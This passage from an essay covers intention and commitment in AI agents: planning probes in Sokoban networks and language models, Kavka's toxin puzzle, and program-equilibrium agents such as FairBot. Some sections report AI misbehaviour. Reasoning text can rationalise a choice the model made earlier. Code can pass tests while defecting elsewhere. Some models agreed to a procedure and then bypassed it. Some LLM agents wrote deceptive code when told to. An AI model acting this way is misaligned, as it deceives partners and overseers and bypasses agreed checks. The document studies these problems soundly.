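Rival routes for the same box suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within about two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two sets of channels, both routes stayed active, which is strong evidence that these connections cause the suppression. Unlike Bratman's filter, the connections favor the stronger route, so a later route might still displace the first if it grew stronger.

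There is less evidence on how the network responds when a better option appears. Bush and colleagues removed a wall during the game to open a shorter route. The network's plan switched to the new route in three of their five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. If so, the network has a kind of stability, but an observer could not distinguish it from a failure to detect the gap in the wall.

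In a related experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two half-built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. So the network can choose a plan over a better one because it is nearer completion. The experiment used only one level, and the researchers had planted both routes, so the network had not settled on either beforehand.

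Another result casts some doubt on whether these routes are intentions. When Bush and colleagues gave the network boards with no agent on them, it still formed routes from boxes to targets, and in some cases the routes later vanished for no known reason. A rational agent wouldn't intend pushes that it knew it couldn't make, but the network may have no way to represent the agent's absence, since its training never included such boards.

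### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, selects a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line of verse. A model could also write rhyming verse without planning, by waiting until the end of the line and then choosing any rhyme that fits.

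If the first line of a couplet ends in "night", for example, patterns of activity for possible rhymes such as "light" and "bright" appear at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. When researchers suppressed the pattern for the planned word and injected a different one, the line ended differently, but only if they did this at the line break. The timing is the best part of the evidence, because a change that worked just before the last word would show only that the model was about to write that word.

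But several candidates are active at the line break, so finding one of them doesn't show that the model has excluded the rest. It is also unclear how common such planning is. Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, in *Where's the Plan?* In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they used activation patching, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the activity at the line break. The other models kept using the rhyme word in the first line, and changing their activity at the line break had almost no effect.

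This is the clearest case of a probe finding information that a model doesn't use. It also illustrates that an agent can act consistently without storing a decision. For example, someone who checks the timetable every time she leaves the house may always catch the same train without ever having decided to.

A planner should also choose the earlier words so that they lead to the rhyme, which corresponds to the test about means. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* defines a model as planning only if the same representation helps to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that lead to it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases. For example, activity for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". Even large models seldom plan far ahead when they write couplets.

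*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests the couplets by injecting a new rhyme into Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, this changed both the last word and the words before it, as if the model were writing towards the new rhyme. The researchers then removed the last word and had the same model complete the line without the injection. It finished with the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that the changed words had done little to prepare for the new one. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, so the answer may depend on how strictly one measures preparation.

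*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment with open models but failed. When the researchers injected a word throughout the writing of a line, it appeared in 1,545 lines, as the first word in 1,540 of them, and never changed the rhyme. This doesn't refute the result for Haiku, because the method finds activity that writes a rhyme word, and a plan might take some other form. But it shows that a pattern associated with a word may only push the model to write that word next.

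### Choices that come before the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer or act. If a model has already chosen, this text could mislead a reader about how firm the choice is.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a search engine. In some cases the probe predicted the decision with very high confidence before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the opposite choice reversed its decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the decision changed, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new one.

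That last finding could mean that the model was only weakly committed to its original choice, or that the researchers replaced the commitment itself and the model then reasoned from the new one as it would have from the old. Changing the activity can't show which explanation is right. A more informative test would leave the activity alone and give the model a moderately good reason to choose differently.

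*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite order in a model that decides whether to act or abstain. The researchers scored a probe by how often it ranked a case with one decision above a case with the other, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.631. The probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the classifier, and 0.976 at the end. Without the text-only comparison, a score of 0.68 might have looked like evidence of an early decision. *Why2Speak* also warns that a probe applied after the reasoning may only be detecting what the model has just written.

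Sometimes a model has an answer available early, but finding a fact is different from deciding what to do. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a question whose answer was Canberra. In the small model Gemma-3-4B-it, "Canberra" ranked first in the researchers' readout at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

A decoded answer can also be one that the model is about to reject. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested a probe on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as it answered multiple-choice questions with four options. In 432 cases where the model was about to mention an option that it would not finally choose, the probe's reading matched that option 79.4 per cent of the time and the final answer only 30.3 per cent. Guessing would give about 25 per cent. One of the experiment's controls failed, and the researchers leave the experiment out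 of their main claim, so the figures need confirmation. But they show how easily one could mistake "the model is about to mention B" for "the model has decided on B". To tell the two apart, a researcher has to test the probe at moments when the next word and the final choice differ.

### Testing whether a stored plan holds

The Sokoban networks are well suited to the missing tests because researchers can read and edit their planned routes square by square. Suppose a box can reach its target by an eastern or a western route of equal length, and the network's current plan uses the eastern one. The researchers write the western route into the path channels once, erase the eastern one, and make no further edits. If the agent is still pushing the box along the western route ten moves later, the edited plan has persisted on its own.

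To test whether the network keeps its plan when a better route opens, they would leave the eastern plan in place and remove a wall to make the western route one square shorter than the eastern one, then two, then four. They would also erase the memory of a copy of the network, put the copy in the same position, and give it a few steps to plan. Suppose the copy chooses the western route in 90 per cent of levels, but the original switches to it in only 20 per cent. Since the board is the same, the difference must come from what the original has stored.

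The original network might have missed the gap in the wall, and the path channels would help to settle this. If activity for the western route rises and then fades, the network found the new route and the old plan suppressed it. If there is no such activity, the network never evaluated that route. The researchers should then block the eastern route in the same levels. An agent that ignores both a small improvement and a blockage is merely stuck, but one that ignores the improvement and replans after the blockage has something like the stability that Bratman describes.

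The researchers could separate plans from forecasts by training a network on a version of the game with a conveyor belt that moves some boxes without the agent's help. If the "box right" channels also became active for boxes on the belt, those channels would represent where boxes are going, whether or not the agent moves them. The researchers would then have to look elsewhere for what the agent has decided to do.

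The same approach could work for a couplet. Once the activity at the line break points to "light", the researchers could insert a few words that make "light" awkward and see whether the model still ends the line with it or switches to an easier rhyme. By making the detour to "light" longer each time, they could measure how long it has to be before the model switches.

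## Can one agent prove its commitment to another?

Suppose Ann had a scanner that never made mistakes, and used it at breakfast to prove to Ben that she intended to meet him for lunch. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes such a scanner and shows why Ben might still want more than proof of her intention.

### A million dollars for an intention

In the toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay Clara a million dollars if a scanner finds at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, and she keeps it even if she never drinks the toxin.

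Clara would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. Her first idea is to form the intention to drink the toxin tonight and drop that intention tomorrow. But if she plans to drop it, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin, and the scanner will find nothing. So she tries to plan on really drinking it, but she can already see that by tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to, because drinking won't affect the money.

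Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. If they were commands that people give themselves, Clara could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention, but not a reason to drink. He compares intentions to beliefs, since reasons for acting limit what people can intend just as evidence limits what they can believe.

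The billionaire's contract forbids Clara to hire someone to kill her if she doesn't drink, or to sign an agreement that would give all her money to the political party she likes least if she doesn't. Either trick would work, because it would give her a reason to drink in the afternoon. She also may not have a hypnotist implant the intention.

### Should Clara drink the toxin?

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that a rational agent can win the money by being ready to drink. McClennen calls this resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the best plan it could carry out and then follows it, even if it would choose differently if it considered its remaining options afresh.

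Gauthier proposes that an agent should follow through on a plan if adopting it and carrying it out leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. If the money is worth 1,000 to Clara and the illness takes away 1, she ends up with 999 by drinking and would have had 0 without the plan, so she should drink. But suppose a country threatens nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack, and the attack comes anyway. Retaliating would leave the country worse off than if it had never made the threat, so by the same test it should not retaliate.

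Bratman replies that Clara can only choose among the options she still has. In the afternoon, leaving the toxin alone is worth 1,000 and drinking it is worth 999. Gauthier's test compares drinking with a past she can no longer bring about. Bratman also considers how an agent will look back on its choice. In his example, a friend offers a second glass of wine to a pianist who has decided to have only one before that evening's performance. The pianist will later be glad he refused, which gives him a reason to keep to his decision at dinner. Clara has no such reason to drink the toxin, because she will never regret leaving it alone.

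Gauthier and McClennen are right that resolute people would leave with more money. But this shows only that it pays to be resolute before the scan, and Bratman can accept that while denying that drinking afterwards is sensible.

### What a scan would tell a partner

The billionaire pays for Clara's intention and doesn't care whether she drinks, but a partner usually cares about the action. In an example from David Hume, two farmers have corn that ripens on different days, and each needs the other's help to bring it in. If the first farmer gets help today, he will have no reason to help his neighbour tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their corn.

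A scan might help if the first farmer is resolute. It would show today that he intends to help tomorrow, which is evidence that he will, since he couldn't intend to help while expecting to change his mind. But he could still change it overnight if someone made him a better offer. If he is not resolute, he is in Clara's position and the scan will find no intention. But the neighbour has no reason to rule out the tricks that Kavka's contract forbids. A penalty for staying at home would give the first farmer a reason to help, and the neighbour could then do without the scan.

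A real detector would also make mistakes. Wapner (2024) replaces Kavka's scanner with a lie detector and cites estimates that current methods are 70 to 80 per cent accurate. If the detector catches 75 per cent of lies, Clara can falsely say that she intends to drink and still have a one in four chance of the money. She would win 250,000 dollars on average without getting ill.

### Programs that compare their code

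An agent could instead disclose the program that will make its later choices. A scan shows the agent's state at midnight, but a program also specifies how the agent will respond to what happens afterwards.

Game theorists usually study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

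| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, though they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. His example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, in which the players cooperate even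 though they play only once.

The method also works for other games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) report in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Tennenholtz proved a program equilibrium can give the players any combination of payoffs they could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

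*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and notes that two economists had described it in the 1980s. CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it rejects many programs that would have cooperated with it. If one player adds a comment to the code or writes the same program in another language, the two programs defect against each other.

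### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues' alternative, FairBot, examines what the other program will do:

FairBot(X): if there is a proof that X cooperates with FairBot, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can prove statements about both. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

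Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either predicted that the programs would defect or gave an invalid argument that they would cooperate.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ now mean "PA proves φ", and let PA ⊢ φ report that it does. The theorem is:

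If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it also proves, even though □φ → φ means only that φ is true if PA proves it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that if φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues' argument has five steps, each of which PA can prove:

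1. □B → A and □A → B. This is how the two programs work.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from step 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This combines steps 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

Each program can find this proof, so both cooperate. The argument uses only the rule that each program follows, so the FairBots can have different code, even in different programming languages.

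Löb's theorem does the surprising work in step 5, and its own proof is short. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. A standard construction gives a sentence ψ that PA can prove equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then φ". PA can then prove each of these:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). This is how we chose ψ.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). PA can combine a proof of "if p then q" with a proof of p.
3. □ψ → □□ψ. If a proof exists, PA can verify it.
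4. □ψ → □φ, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □ψ → φ, from step 4 and our assumption.
6. ψ, from steps 1 and 5.
7. □ψ, because step 6 completed a proof of ψ.
8. φ, from steps 5 and 7.

If both programs had defected, each would also have been doing what the other did, just as Lena's certainty that she would stay in bed was one of two self-fulfilling predictions. The programs cooperate because they look for a proof of cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two such programs prove that they will defect and then do so, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the argument above with the two actions exchanged.

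FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely take 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. For this second proof, it has to assume that PA is consistent, because FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only when there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would prove anything.

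### Would FairBot drink the toxin?

Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms. One has just proved that the other will cooperate. Nothing it prints now can affect the other's answer, so it seems that printing "defect" would earn it 3 instead of 2. Clara reasoned the same way about the afternoon.

But a program that printed "defect" here would not be FairBot, and the opponent had read FairBot's code. Critch argues that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, so the extra point was never available. FairBot behaves like McClennen's resolute agent, and it cannot reconsider because its designer didn't include a step for doing so.

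This gives the neighbouring farmer what he wanted from the scan, if he can read the program that will decide whether to help him. It doesn't settle whether Clara should drink, because Bratman's objection was about what is rational for an agent that can reconsider its decision.

### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot has no limit on how long it searches for a proof, so no computer could run it. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, considers only proofs of fewer than k characters and defects if it finds none. To show that two copies still cooperate, he proved a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs. Here p(k) is a statement about the number k, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself", and □ₙ means "PA has a proof of at most n characters":

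If PA ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some number m, PA ⊢ for all k > m, p(k).

The limit f(k) must grow fast enough with k, and a rate somewhat faster than the logarithm of k should suffice. FairBotₖ satisfies the first line because it cooperates whenever it finds a proof, so two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Critch extended the result to different programs, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will.

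Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked the result for two copies with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the models. The check establishes that the programs would cooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues describe the search for proofs as computationally impractical, and they proved what the programs would choose instead of running them.

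A length limit may also make FairBotₖ defect against a program that would have cooperated. Suppose FairBotₖ meets a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular rival, which it identifies by searching for a proof that its opponent is that rival. Against FairBotₖ this search fails, so the program will cooperate. To prove that the program will cooperate, FairBotₖ has to prove that the search fails, and a proof that no short proof exists may be very long. Whether it fits within the limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If it doesn't fit, FairBotₖ defects.

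### Running the other program

A program could run its opponent to see what it does, instead of looking for a proof. If both programs do this, each runs a copy of the other, which in turn runs another copy, and neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what that program does.

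Suppose ε is 0.1 and two of these programs meet. They start an average of nine nested simulations before one program cooperates without starting another. The program simulating it then cooperates too, as does every program above that one, so both players always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 10 per cent of the time, so it loses slightly more than FairBot, which would lose nothing. The defector averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 points, but its designer would have earned 2 by submitting a cooperative program.

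Cooper and colleagues point out that this program is easy to write and works even if the other program is too complicated to prove anything about. But it doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, so with ε at 0.1 every simulation would start 1.8 more on average, and the simulations might never end. They solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Each program passes a shorter list to the programs it simulates, so every level is closer to the end. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's comparison of code can.

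### Can a program check every other program?

No, because by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For any program P, one can write an opponent that runs P and then cooperates. This opponent cooperates only if P stops. A procedure that could always predict cooperation could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

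This limits how many opponents FairBot can recognise as cooperative, but FairBot stays safe without classifying every program because it defects whenever it finds no proof. Designers who want its cooperation therefore have a reason to write programs that are easy to check, which Critch and colleagues see as one advantage of such agents. Model checking succeeded for a similar reason, because the agents it was used on had few enough states to search.

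A checker can also test for a simpler property than the one that matters. Cooper and colleagues check whether a program ever reads its private random numbers, because Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether the program's choice depends on them. This test wrongly rejects a program that reads the numbers and ignores them, but the program's designer can easily remove the unnecessary step.

### Is the disclosed code the code that runs?

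Suppose Clara shows another company the code of her FairBot, and the company's own FairBot proves that Clara's will cooperate. Although her FairBot can't reconsider, Clara, as its designer, still can. If she can secretly run a program that defects, she will earn 3 instead of 2. The company can foresee this, just as Clara could foresee at midnight that she wouldn't drink.

The theorems assume that each agent's disclosed source code is genuine, so they don't address this problem. Critch and colleagues define the disclosed source as a valid copy of the agent's code, and Barasz and colleagues call "the perfectly reliable exchange of source code" the most artificial part of their setup.

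Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. They prove that if both players can do this, the only outcomes in which each submits a single program and neither gains by changing it are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still defect despite disclosing their code.

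Partial disclosure can also be useful. Duclaux and colleagues also calculated what happens when a program has only partial information about which of eight programs it faces, and cooperates if the probability of facing a suitable one is high enough. With more information, the players could generally sustain more cooperation, though there were small exceptions when they had very little. The information's usefulness depends on whether it would change if the opponent's behaviour did. If a company sees only how a program behaves in certain tests, Clara can submit one that passes them all and defects everywhere else. The tests protect the company only if her program can't tell them from the real game.

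One remedy is to run the same copy of the program that is disclosed. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs stored on a shared public ledger. Anyone can read such a contract, and the computers that maintain the ledger also execute it, so its author can't secretly run something else. But the contract can enforce only what the ledger controls, such as a payment, and not a physical task such as a robot bringing in the corn.

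Another remedy is a chip that reports a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded. The company can compare this with the fingerprint of the code it checked. The company then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and it still needs to know that no other program can override the one on the chip.

### What if the agent is a language model?

A language model's source code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The model's behaviour depends on billions of learned values, and the same code would run a cooperative model or a treacherous one. Disclosing those values as well would reveal everything that determines how the model responds, but Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible.

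The company could run a copy of the model instead, as Oesterheld's program would. The copy's behavior in that simulation is good evidence only if the model receives the same kind of input when it acts for real. Cooper and colleagues also suggest treating the model's written instructions as the program. Another company could read these easily, but models don't always follow instructions, and some models in the earlier experiments agreed to a procedure and then bypassed it.

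*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as "approximate interpreters" of each other's policies. This replaces FairBot's proof with a model's prediction of what the other policy will do. The prediction takes far less computation than a proof, but it can be wrong, and an opponent could write its policy to mislead the model.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models make such judgements. They collected 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2 per cent of the time after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.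 So it wasn't relying mainly on names, but at best it misjudged about one program in eight. The task was also easier than FairBot's, because the opponent's behaviour was fixed and neither player read the other's code.

They then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code as input. After ten rounds, both agents could study the results and write new programs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their points, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead the reader, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

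These agents didn't cooperate in the way FairBots do. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first set of games and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they came to rely on simple rules such as repeating the opponent's last move, which work without access to code because the game has several rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which of the three types would spread in a population, and on that basis say that the agents reached approximate program equilibria. A program equilibrium requires that no other program would have earned more, which their calculation doesn't test.

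The experiment does suggest a practical way to check a commitment when the network itself can't be read. A company could let its model write a short program and give only that program the power to act. The company's partner could then check the program, or require a formal proof about it, without knowing anything about the model's learned values. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't try formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models could pass it. The partner would also have to make sure the model couldn't replace the program after the check.
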